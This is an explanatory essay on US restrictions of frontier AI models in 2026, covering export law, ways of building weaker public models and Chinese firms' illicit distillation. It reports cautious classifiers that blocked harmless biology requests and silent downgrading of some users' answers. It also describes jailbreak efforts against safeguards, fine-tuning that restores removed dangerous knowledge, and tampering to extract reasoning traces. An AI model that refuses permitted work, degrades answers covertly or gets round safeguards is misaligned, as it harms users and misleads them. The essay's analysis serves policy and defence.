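Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for a particular export. The Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. They take effect immediately, without public consultation. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the Anthropic letter and did not need to.

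The government had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers how the law applies to the weights, the model's answers and the use of a running model. Weights are the clearest case, because giving controlled technology to a foreigner counts as an export even inside the United States. But customers never receive the weights, so controlling the weights would mainly affect a company's foreign employees. The America First Policy Institute says more than half of the researchers at the top AI companies are foreign, so such a control would seriously harm those companies' research.

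Some of a model's answers might count as exports if they contained information needed to build or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. It is much less clear that merely using the model counts as one. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet, and in January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the controls to remote use.

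The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical of the order. The regulation that Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users in particular countries, including Russia and China, yet he restricted every foreign national. Existing rules treat cloud computing as a service outside export control, and someone who sends a question to Fable never sees its weights or code. The government could reply that access is equivalent to a copy because a foreign lab can distil a model by collecting its answers. The essay responds by comparing distillation to reverse-engineering ordinary software. Engineers can laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, but the rules do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The comparison is persuasive if distillation is slow and recovers little of the model's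 ability, but less so if it recovers most of it with little effort.

Two Democratic and two Republican House members raised similar doubts while the models were offline. In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked whether the department had followed the public notice process for controlling emerging technologies and whether other available models had the same abilities.

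No court answered these questions. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). It dropped the case once the controls ended. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual rules under which companies challenge federal agencies. A future plaintiff would have to show that the department exceeded its powers under the statute or violated the Constitution, and the restriction might well end before a judge ruled.

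### Constitutional objections

Under the First Amendment, courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are government bans on speech before anyone hears it. Mark and Scher argue that classifying AI research would be a classic prior restraint. The government would have to show that publication threatened direct, immediate and irreparable harm. It failed that test in 1971, when it tried to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. A law that classified a training method as soon as a researcher thought of it would face the same test.

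In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule requiring him to get a licence before publishing his encryption program. The courts that heard his case treated source code as speech because programmers read it, but an appeals court did not extend this to the machine-readable version. That decision is not binding, and the law remains unsettled. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights, which nobody can read as an argument or an idea. They think it probably does protect text that people write with a model's help, which would give users a better speech claim than the developer.

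Mark and Scher expect courts to be more lenient towards a system in which developers need approval before release, because judges have long accepted licensing with procedural safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required a censor to decide quickly, obtain prompt review by a judge and carry the burden of proof. Under a similar system for AI, officials could block a dangerous model, but they would have to justify each refusal and could not hold back every company's best model indefinitely. Mark and Scher also believe that Congress would have to create the system, since courts are reluctant to let agencies claim major new powers under old statutes.

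The Fifth Amendment requires due process before the federal government deprives anyone of property. Mark and Scher consider this a minor obstacle to an approval system, provided the law makes clear when a company acquires a right to release its model. A company whose product is already on sale has a stronger claim than one that has not yet launched, which gives officials a reason to intervene early. Anthropic received little process in June. Lutnick's letter of 30 June expressly reserved the government's right to reimpose the controls. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the letter set no criteria for doing so and provided for no notice, hearing or appeal. The law firm represented Legion, so it had a side in the dispute.

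If the government took the weights for itself, it would probably also owe compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. Because frontier training runs cost so much, the compensation for even one model could be large.

### From July to the Super Intelligence Force

By July, the administration was also deciding which organisations could have early access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relays a CNBC report, based on two people familiar with the matter, that the government now had to approve the companies' lists of partners under a programme called Gold Eagle. The White House described participation as voluntary, but companies had a reason to take part because Kessler had told the House committee that his bureau had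 "tools at our disposal" to restrict models from developers who did not follow the process in the June order.

Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate AI policy and recommend how to oversee the technology, and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Its recommendations are due within 120 days, by 1 February 2027. Clayton's early statements were mostly about accidents. MeriTalk (2026) reported that on 17 October he said companies were responsible for what their AI systems did, and that the force was considering mandatory incident reports. He cited a case in which Anthropic's AI agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing. He also said the government should stay informed without holding developers back, which does not suggest that he plans to restrict releases permanently.

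Congress has considered narrower measures. Besides the remote access bill, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists a bill that would require evaluations before some models are released and a discussion draft on transparency and security testing. These measures would give officials more information about models or more control over foreigners' access to them, but not a general power to keep a safe, privately built model from Americans.

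### Holding a model back permanently

The government can act quickly. Anthropic withdrew two models within hours of receiving a letter, and OpenAI limited a launch after a request. But both restrictions ended within three weeks, and government reviews under the June order last at most 30 days. Officials also had reason to end the Anthropic dispute quickly because, as Rozenshtein observed, a long ban could have shaken confidence in the American AI industry.

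Export law would be a poor basis for a longer restriction. Lutnick's order applied only to foreign nationals, and Americans lost access because Anthropic could not tell which customers were foreign. With a few months' notice, it could have checked customers' passports and kept selling to Americans. A permanent control would therefore leave the model available to US citizens and residents, any of whom could pass its answers to someone abroad. Even a complete ban would come too late if a company had already published the weights, as Forrest (2026) also notes in *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released*.

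Informal pressure could last longer, because it needs no statute and leaves no order for a judge to strike down. AI companies depend on the government for contracts and export permission, and after June they know how quickly it can shut down a product. A president could keep asking for one more month of testing or a shorter list of approved customers. This would work only while every leading company complied, and OpenAI objected publicly on the first day. A company willing to lose government business could refuse and make officials defend a formal order in court.

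Most of the legal obstacles disappear if the developer agrees to secrecy, since no federal law requires it to sell its best model. If Congress funded the training, the government could also commission a model under a contract that gave it ownership of the weights, then classify them under the 2009 order without a new law.

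## How the weaker public model is made

A developer that withholds its strongest model can still offer the public an older checkpoint, a smaller model trained to imitate the withheld one, a version with particular abilities removed, or the same weights behind safeguards. It can also combine these methods. They differ most in what a user can reach after getting past the company's defences, which may be a weak model or the withheld one.

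### Releasing an older checkpoint

The simplest way to make the public model is to use an earlier checkpoint of the withheld one, as in the Heron example. Engineers still have to give the checkpoint the usual further training and safety tests before sale, but they can avoid this work by keeping the previous finished model on the market instead.

Releasing an old checkpoint takes almost no extra training, but the checkpoint has as many weights as the new model and is just as expensive to run. It is also somewhat worse at everything, and the developer can only choose how far back to go. If the model learned to find software vulnerabilities at about the same time as it became a good programmer, any checkpoint old enough to be safe would also be poor at programming. If the developer publishes the checkpoint's weights, a well-funded user can continue training it.

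When a customer asks Anthropic's Fable 5 for help with certain dangerous subjects, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete those requests.

### Distilling a smaller student

Distillation requires a trained teacher model, a large body of text and a smaller student model, which is usually untrained. Given a passage, a language model scores every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. A function called softmax converts the scores to probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

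In ordinary training, the student learns from the token that actually comes next in the text. The loss, which is the number that training tries to reduce, is the negative logarithm of the probability the student gave to that token. In distillation, the student learns from all of the teacher's probabilities. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced the classic version in 2015, and Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, give its loss as:

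loss = −τ² × Σ p × log q

Here p is the teacher's probability for a token, q is the student's, and Σ sums over all tokens. The temperature, τ, divides every score before softmax. A temperature above 1 moves some probability from the most likely token to the others, so the student learns more about how the teacher ranks the unlikely ones. The factor τ² stops a high temperature from making the training steps too small.

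Suppose that the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and that there are only three tokens to choose from:

| Token | Teacher's score | Teacher, τ = 1 | Teacher, τ = 2 | Student's score | Student, τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 4 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 2 | 57.6% |
| Sydney | 2 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 0 | 21.2% |
| banana | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 0 | 21.2% |

The student already favours Canberra, but it gives Sydney and banana the same probability. At a temperature of 2, its loss is:

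−4 × (0.665 log 0.576 + 0.245 log 0.212 + 0.090 log 0.212) ≈ 3.5

The student would reach the lowest possible loss, about 3.3, by matching the teacher's probabilities exactly. A training step raises the student's scores for Canberra and Sydney and lowers its score for banana, so the student starts to learn that Sydney is a much more sensible mistake than banana.

The developer could instead train the student on text the teacher has written, with each token picked at random according to the teacher's probabilities. Here the teacher would most likely pick Canberra. The training step would then raise the student's score for Canberra and lower its scores for Sydney and banana equally, so the student would learn nothing about the difference between them. It would need many samples to learn that Sydney is more likely than banana, because the teacher would write Sydney about 12 times in 100 and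 banana fewer than twice. With enough samples, training on text gives the same result as matching the teacher's probabilities at a temperature of 1. Outsiders usually see only text, so they learn less from each answer than the developer, which can read all of its own model's scores.

Softening turns out to be optional. Busbridge and colleagues, most of whom work at Apple, got their best students at a temperature of 1. They trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion weights, on up to 512 billion tokens, and found that a formula could predict a student's loss on ordinary text to within about 1%:

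student's loss = teacher's loss + G × (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

N is the number of weights in the student, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. A, B, α, β and γ are positive constants fitted to the experiments. The part in brackets shrinks, with diminishing returns, as the developer uses a larger student or more text. An infinitely large student trained on infinite text would match the teacher. The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss.

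G, the difference between the student's loss and the teacher's, grows as the teacher gets stronger relative to the student, so a better teacher can produce a worse student. For example, if a developer replaces a teacher that has a loss of 2.2 with one that has a loss of 2.0, and G rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the student's loss rises from 2.4 to 2.5. This problem is called the capacity gap. It suggests that a withheld model could be too strong to teach a very small public model well, and that the developer might do better with a medium-sized teacher.

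Distillation also takes more computing than the student's size suggests. Training a model on a token takes about three times as much computing as running it once. If the teacher needs ten times as much computing per token as the student, then for every 3 units used to train the student, the developer uses 10 to run the teacher. Training the teacher on the same text would have taken 30. Busbridge and colleagues conclude that a developer who wants just one small model, and has no teacher, should train it without distillation. Distillation is worthwhile when the teacher already exists or will teach several students, as is the case for a company with a withheld model. Even then, ordinary training matches distillation if the student gets enough computing.

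Meta did something similar with its Llama 4 models in April 2025. It published the weights of two models, Scout and Maverick, and described a third, Behemoth, a model with two trillion weights that it had used to train both but had not released (Willison, 2025, *Initial impressions of Llama 4*). These models use only some of their weights for each token, 17 billion in Scout and Maverick and 288 billion in Behemoth. Composio's *Notes on Llama 4* quotes Meta as saying that its loss combined Behemoth's probabilities with the actual text and changed the balance between them during training.

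Meta had not planned to withhold Behemoth. According to TechRepublic's *Meta Delays Its Next Big AI Launch*, Meta intended to present the model in April 2025, then postponed it to June and then again, while critics inside and outside the company questioned whether large models had stopped improving. *The Llama 4 Herd*, a set of technical notes from January 2026, still described Behemoth as a model that Meta had previewed. Meta eventually abandoned it, reportedly because it performed poorly. The case shows that the public can keep using students even if the teacher is never released. It is weaker evidence about how good the students of a successful frontier model would be, and the formula doesn't settle that either, since Behemoth was more than 100 times the size of the largest model in the Apple experiments.

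A distilled model is safer than its teacher mainly because it is smaller. Unless the developer intervenes, it picks up some of the teacher's dangerous abilities along with the useful ones.

### Removing chosen abilities

A developer that wants a public model to be good at medicine but bad at bioweapons can try to remove the bioweapons ability after training. One family of methods, called unlearning, trains the model to give useless answers on a chosen subject. But the knowledge usually stays in the weights, and anyone who has the weights can bring it back with fine-tuning, a little more training on relevant text. Existing safeguards of this kind typically fail within several hundred fine-tuning steps.

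In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from ever learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They filtered such text out of the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The filter flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a keyword list. In the strict version, they removed every flagged document, which was 8.4% of documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a short final stage. In the milder version, a small AI classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage and kept those it judged harmless, which reduced the share removed there to 5.0%. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

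The researchers tested the models on questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but harmless in itself. They had to fix the test first, because a model could score 46% on the four-option questions by choosing the longest answer. When the filtered models had to judge each answer without seeing the others, they did no better than chance. On tests of general ability, they scored about as well as a model trained on the unfiltered data.

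The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. But the attack took only about 17 hours on two Nvidia chips, and an attacker could easily run it for longer. O'Brien and colleagues argue that an attacker's main difficulty would be finding good text to train on. The harmless dataset and tests they used had cost over $200,000 to make, and a dangerous dataset might be much harder to put together.

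Some of that resistance may also have little to do with the missing knowledge. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that rewriting the weights in a form that gives the same answers can change which of the *Deep Ignorance* models relearns fastest.

A filtered model can also still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt. When the researchers gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered well. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text, prevented this, but no safeguard worked against fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a company that kept the weights on its own servers could use this weakness to its advantage by selling everyone the filtered model and connecting only trusted users to a library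 of the missing information.

Filtering whole documents also discards harmless text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. Their largest model with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. Both methods worked better as models got larger. Filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, the field closest to medicine, and caused no visible loss in other sciences or the humanities.

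Filtering has to happen before training, so it can't help a company that has already trained its withheld model. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts from an existing model. The researchers trained the model to suppress an ability, then trained a new model to imitate it. The new model copied the behaviour but not the hidden knowledge, because it was not given the weights where that knowledge was stored.

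One experiment shows why it matters that the student starts untrained. Researchers trained a small model on English and Korean, and an otherwise identical model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs almost perfectly. The bilingual model still relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it. They also trained a new student from scratch to match the same outputs, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

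Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried partly damaging the suppressed model and repairing it by distillation. To damage it, they shrank its weights and added random noise:

new weights = (1 − α) × old weights + α × β × noise

When α is 0, the model keeps all its weights and its hidden knowledge. When α and β are both 1, it starts again from nothing. Higher values of α made the ability harder to recover, but the model then took more computing to repair. At its strongest, the method matched full retraining on filtered data in resisting relearning, while using 60% to 80% of the computing and needing labels for only 0.01% of the training data. A developer that already plans to distil a public model could therefore remove an ability during distillation with fairly little extra effort.

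The results were weaker on a more realistic model, Google's Gemma-2-2B, where the researchers removed knowledge relevant to biological weapons and hacking. The method made that knowledge harder to recover, but scores on a broad knowledge test fell by an average of 4.88%. The researchers think they used too little repair training, with only 0.015% as much text as the original training. A company with more computing power might lose less, but they did not test this.

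Filtering requires a separate training run for each version of a model with different abilities. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tried to produce all the versions in one run by adding a small removable module to the model for each sensitive subject. Text on virology, for example, always updates the virology module and only sometimes updates the rest of the model. Switching off the module removes most of what the model learned about virology.

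For five versions, the method needed a fifth of the computing that filtering did and gave similar results in models of up to 5 billion weights. It also did better when half of the training text had no subject labels. In that test, the modular model without its sensitive modules predicted sensitive text as well as an ordinary model trained with 60% of the computing, while the filtered model matched one trained with 85%. Both models still retained much of the sensitive knowledge, so careful labelling still matters.

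A government project could use this method to train one model, keep it whole on a classified network and publish a copy without the sensitive modules. But the researchers haven't tested it at frontier scale, and they don't know whether later training on conversations would weaken the separation between those modules and the rest of the model. They attacked their models with only about half a million tokens of fine-tuning, compared with 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*. Making parts removable can also reduce a model's general ability. In a related experiment on a model trained on Wikipedia, *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) found that one version of the technique left the model about as good as a filtered model that had completed only a fifth of its training.

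Researchers are also trying to make removed knowledge harder to relearn. *DETER* (2026) periodically trains the model against the text that a filter would throw away, to slow down anyone who later fine-tunes the model on the subject.

All of these methods work better for some abilities than for others. Facts about a virus appear in a small share of documents, so a developer can remove them without much damage to the model's other abilities. Hacking depends on a general understanding of software, which the developer wants to keep. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to separate abilities cleanly when they overlap this much. Cybersecurity was one of their sensitive subjects, but they measured how well their models predicted research papers on it, which is a poor measure of whether a model could break into a computer. This is a serious gap in the evidence, because hacking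 was the ability that prompted the June restrictions.

### Serving the same weights behind safeguards

A developer can also leave the model intact and control how people use it. Anthropic did this with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one underlying model, the first for the public and the second for vetted users.

Separate AI systems called classifiers check the traffic to and from Fable for signs of misuse. If they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to distil the model, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the customer is told about the switch. Anthropic said this affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that in the rest Fable performed essentially as well as Mythos. The capability gap between Fable and Mythos is therefore mainly in those few subjects.

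Anthropic set the classifiers to be cautious, so they also block harmless requests. At launch, Opus answered most questions on biology and chemistry, including ones from researchers with no interest in weapons. The company planned to let selected biomedical researchers use Fable with the cybersecurity safeguards but without the biology and chemistry ones. A developer can grant or withdraw this kind of access without training another model.

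This design costs little to set up because it needs no second training run, although Anthropic has to run the classifiers and keep Opus available. It doesn't make the main model cheaper to run, and Anthropic charged the same price for Fable and Mythos. The company kept the design when it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September.

The main weakness is that Fable's weights contain all of Mythos's abilities. Someone who jailbreaks Fable gets the withheld model's abilities for as long as the jailbreak works, whereas jailbreaking a distilled or filtered model gives access only to the abilities that model still has. The developer also can't publish Fable's weights, since nothing would force users to run the classifiers alongside them.

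Before the launch, Anthropic reported that outside researchers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak without finding one. It also reported that Fable complied with none of an external partner's harmful single-message requests, even when the partner used 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. However, the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test, and Amazon's researchers found their narrower one soon after the launch.

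Those tests could show only that particular people had failed to get through, and attackers have much longer to try. Anthropic's stated aim was to make jailbreaks slow and expensive enough for the company to catch them before anyone used them widely. It therefore began retaining records of all traffic to these models for 30 days, partly to spot attacks spread across many requests. The company can fix these safeguards after a failure, as it did in June with a new classifier, whereas a developer that has published a filtered model's weights can't take them back if someone restores the missing ability.

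| Route | Cost to the developer | Quality of the public model | Control over what is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older checkpoint | Almost no extra training; as expensive to run as the withheld model | Somewhat worse at everything | Very little; the developer chooses only the date |
| Smaller student | Student's training plus the cost of running the teacher; cheap to serve | Depends on the student's size, the amount of text and how well the teacher suits it | Little, unless the developer removes abilities from the teacher first |
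| Filtered training data | Under 1% extra for filtering, but a separate training run for each version | Little general loss in small models; untested at the frontier | Good for specialised knowledge, poor for abilities such as hacking that overlap with useful ones |
| Unlearning, then distillation | 60–80% of retraining in small experiments | 4.88% lower on a broad test in the most realistic experiment | Fairly good if the student starts fresh; weaker if the developer reuses the old weights |
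| Removable modules | One training run for all versions | Close to filtering in models of up to 5 billion weights | Similar to filtering, and better when many documents lack labels |
| Same weights behind safeguards | No extra training; constant monitoring, and full running costs | Same as the withheld model except on blocked subjects | Precise and adjustable, but lost whenever a jailbreak works |

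## How rivals copy a public model from its answers

A competitor can distil a public model from its answers, without access to its weights. Developers call this illicit distillation when the copier does it covertly and on a large scale.

### From answers to a competing model

A rival needs prompts that resemble the work it wants its own model to do, such as fixing a program or analysing a spreadsheet. It sends them to the public model (the teacher), saves the replies, and fine-tunes its own model (the student) on them. The student is normally already a working language model, because a model with random weights would learn little from a few million exchanges.

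The teacher's reasoning is more useful to a rival copying it than its final answers. Recent models write out a long series of intermediate steps, often called a reasoning trace, before they reply. The answer to a maths problem may be a single number, but the trace shows the student model how to reach it.

*The Distillation Game* (2026) measured the difference with Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model from Meta. The researchers trained copies of it on traces from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, and compared them with a copy trained only on questions and answers. The GSM8K test contains school word problems, and the MATH test contains harder competition problems.

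| What the student trained on | Score on GSM8K | Score on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Gemini traces | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Claude traces | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| GPT traces | 54.8% | 14.8% |

On the school problems, the traces raised the student's score by about 50 points. On the competition problems, they raised it only one to five points more than training on answers alone, possibly because the model was too small to follow the harder reasoning. The untrained model scored almost zero on the school problems, suggesting that part of the gain there came from learning to write out its working, which is more a habit than a new ability. The student also learned from summaries of the reasoning, but less than from full traces.

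The copier can then improve the student with its own reinforcement learning. This training rewards attempts that work, whether or not they resemble the teacher's, so the student can eventually overtake the teacher. The copier can also use the teacher in this training, to write tens of thousands of practice tasks or to grade answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme.

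Copiers mostly target step-by-step reasoning, programming and the use of software tools, general skills that show up clearly in text. Anthropic says that in its own experiments distillation improved all of these significantly, with fewer exchanges than the copiers had collected. Obscure facts transfer less well, since the student learns only those that come up in the answers. The teacher's safeguards do not transfer. A copier also has to supply the student model, and a competitive one requires a large training run on the copier's own chips.

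Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that a model distilled from a frontier model can help people gain dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking, even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. Anthropic wants the government to act against copiers, so it has an interest in this finding. The finding is still plausible, because a model that reasons better will do better at most things.

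### What the developers and the US government allege

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges (a request and its reply) with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

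By September Anthropic had counted further campaigns from seven Chinese companies. It published these figures for five of them, which EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) sets beside the period that each covers:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
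| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The totals are hard to compare because they cover very different periods. DeepSeek's comes to about 860,000 exchanges a day, more than three times Moonshot's daily average, although its total is half the size. The counts also changed over time. In June, Anthropic told senators that Alibaba was responsible for 28.8 million exchanges between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. The later count covers different months, and Anthropic may have identified more of the traffic by then.

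Anthropic says that Alibaba used the transcripts to train three generations of its Qwen models. It also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and saved the exchanges for training. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days and showed its customers Claude's replies as if its own Kimi model had written them. The exchanges gave Moonshot realistic prompts as well as good answers. One of the affected customers, whom Anthropic thinks probably worked with the Chinese military, had uploaded surveillance footage of a single person for analysis.

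Other American developers have made similar complaints. In a February memo to House lawmakers, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American companies' capabilities, according to a CNN report relayed by the website dearhueman. This year Google published its own account of distillation campaigns.

On 8 September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI backed the companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. They also call DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because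 it leaves out the cost of the copied data.

Some details of the advisory are hard to reconcile with the dates. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after the first versions of both. DeepSeek kept updating them and could have trained a later version on GPT-5's answers, but the agencies do not distinguish between versions. They also say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Fable 5. By Francis's account, Fable 5 had been on general sale for only about ten days in total when K3's weights came out, so Moonshot would have had to collect and use the data very late in K3's training.

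The government has so far threatened more than it has done. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in July that sanctions were "on the table", along with the Entity List, a Commerce Department blacklist that restricts exports to listed foreign firms. The September advisory recommended defences to American companies and announced no penalties. Existing export controls do not cover large-scale distillation, according to *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

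Private lawsuits would be difficult too. Some legal specialists told the Wall Street Journal that distillation alone probably isn't theft, because a model's output is unlikely to count as intellectual property and the copier learns from that output without reproducing it (the article appears in Hindustan Times as *Is China Stealing American AI?*). A developer could sue for breach of its terms of service, but it would have to prove who was behind accounts run by overseas middlemen.

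### Denials and doubts

Most of the public replies have come from the Chinese government. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in September, and neither did Z.ai in October. China's Commerce Ministry called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound". Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress to its own strength in science and technology, according to *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*, a CNN report reprinted by WHDH. Neither reply addressed the specific accounts and exchanges Anthropic described.

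Some American researchers accept that the copying happened but say that distillation is not the main reason for Chinese companies' recent advances, though it may have helped them earlier. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, holds this view, which carries some weight because OpenAI is one of the accusers. Anthropic also gives a broader explanation than the agencies do. Its policy paper *2028* (2026) attributes the small gap between Chinese and American models to the Chinese companies' talent, their use of loopholes in chip export controls, and distillation.

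The sheer volume of copying does not settle the matter, because copying is cheap. Suppose that each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens and cost $25 per million tokens:

151 million × 2,000 tokens × $25 per million tokens ≈ $7.5 million

Long prompts could multiply that bill several times, while shared subscriptions and stolen accounts would reduce it. Either way, the bill would be small compared with the $1 billion or so that a frontier training run costs, and a company would pay it for a modest improvement. Alibaba's spending is therefore weak evidence that it needed Claude to build Qwen.

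Few estimates exist of how much time distillation saves. The three agencies say it shortens development significantly but give no figure. In May Anthropic estimated that American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones, and thought a lead of 12 to 24 months was possible if the government closed the chip loopholes and disrupted distillation. If that is right, the loopholes and distillation together save Chinese companies perhaps half a year to a year and a half. Anthropic didn't say how much of that comes from distillation, and it was arguing for both policies.

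Anthropic has tightened its defences since the summer, and the effect on Chinese models may provide better evidence. If Chinese companies depend heavily on Claude, their next few models should fall further behind the American ones. If those models keep pace, Ball is probably right, although the companies could also have switched to copying GPT or Gemini.

### Defences, and their cost to honest customers

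Developers protect the reasoning traces first. Anthropic encrypts Claude's traces so that a programmer's software can send them back with the next request but nobody outside the company can read them. Copiers still recovered some by tampering with the conversation around a trace. Anthropic's API now rejects a request if the messages before a trace differ from those that produced it.

Honest programmers also edit earlier messages, usually to shorten a long conversation by summarising its older parts. Anthropic's help page *Preserved thinking* tells them to adapt their software or let the API discard the old reasoning, which can significantly increase the tokens they pay for. The rule covers every account on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On several other recent models, it covers only accounts opened since 31 August, because Anthropic sees the most abuse from new accounts.

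Developers can also look for unusual patterns of use, such as an account that runs day and night. Anthropic's classifiers block requests that seem designed to draw out Claude's reasoning, and the company has banned tens of thousands of accounts. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, reports early evidence that copiers are collecting 90% to 99% less data. The company says it blocks under 0.1% of harmless requests by mistake, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that the company turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic.

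A 99% reduction may still leave a copier with enough exchanges to be useful. One per cent of Alibaba's total would be 1.5 million exchanges, ten times as many as Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. Anthropic did not say how few exchanges its own experiments had needed. Its measurements also cannot include copiers it has failed to notice. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) notes that companies can also buy records of other people's conversations with Claude, which is much harder to stop.

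Another defence is to let copiers collect the data but make it less useful for training. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), the teacher first reasons normally, and a second step then rewrites the trace so that a student learns less from it. Two capable open-weight students, with 4 and 8 billion weights, scored lower after training on rewritten traces. Telling the teacher to write unhelpful traces in one step had almost no effect, and students stayed within 3% of the accuracy they reached with normal traces.

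Results like these may overstate the protection. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) criticises existing tests for ignoring copiers who adapt, for instance by choosing their questions carefully or cleaning up the answers before training. It proposes testing each defence against copiers with different budgets for requests and for prompts.

Altered answers can also reach customers who have done nothing wrong. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it silently downgraded some requests connected with advanced AI development, according to Fortune (2026). AI researchers objected. Someone who tested Fable without knowing about the downgrade could have published a wrong result. Anthropic apologised within two days and made the switch to Opus 4.8 visible. WinBuzzer (2026), which describes the safeguard as a defence against distillation, notes that copiers can probe a visible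 defence more easily.

Three months later the NSA, CISA and the FBI advised developers to subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers, which was much the same thing Anthropic had apologised for. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that developers could move suspects to weaker models without telling them. A developer that follows this advice must be very sure of its suspicions, because an honest customer would have no way to notice a mistake and complain.

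### Copying when the best model is withheld

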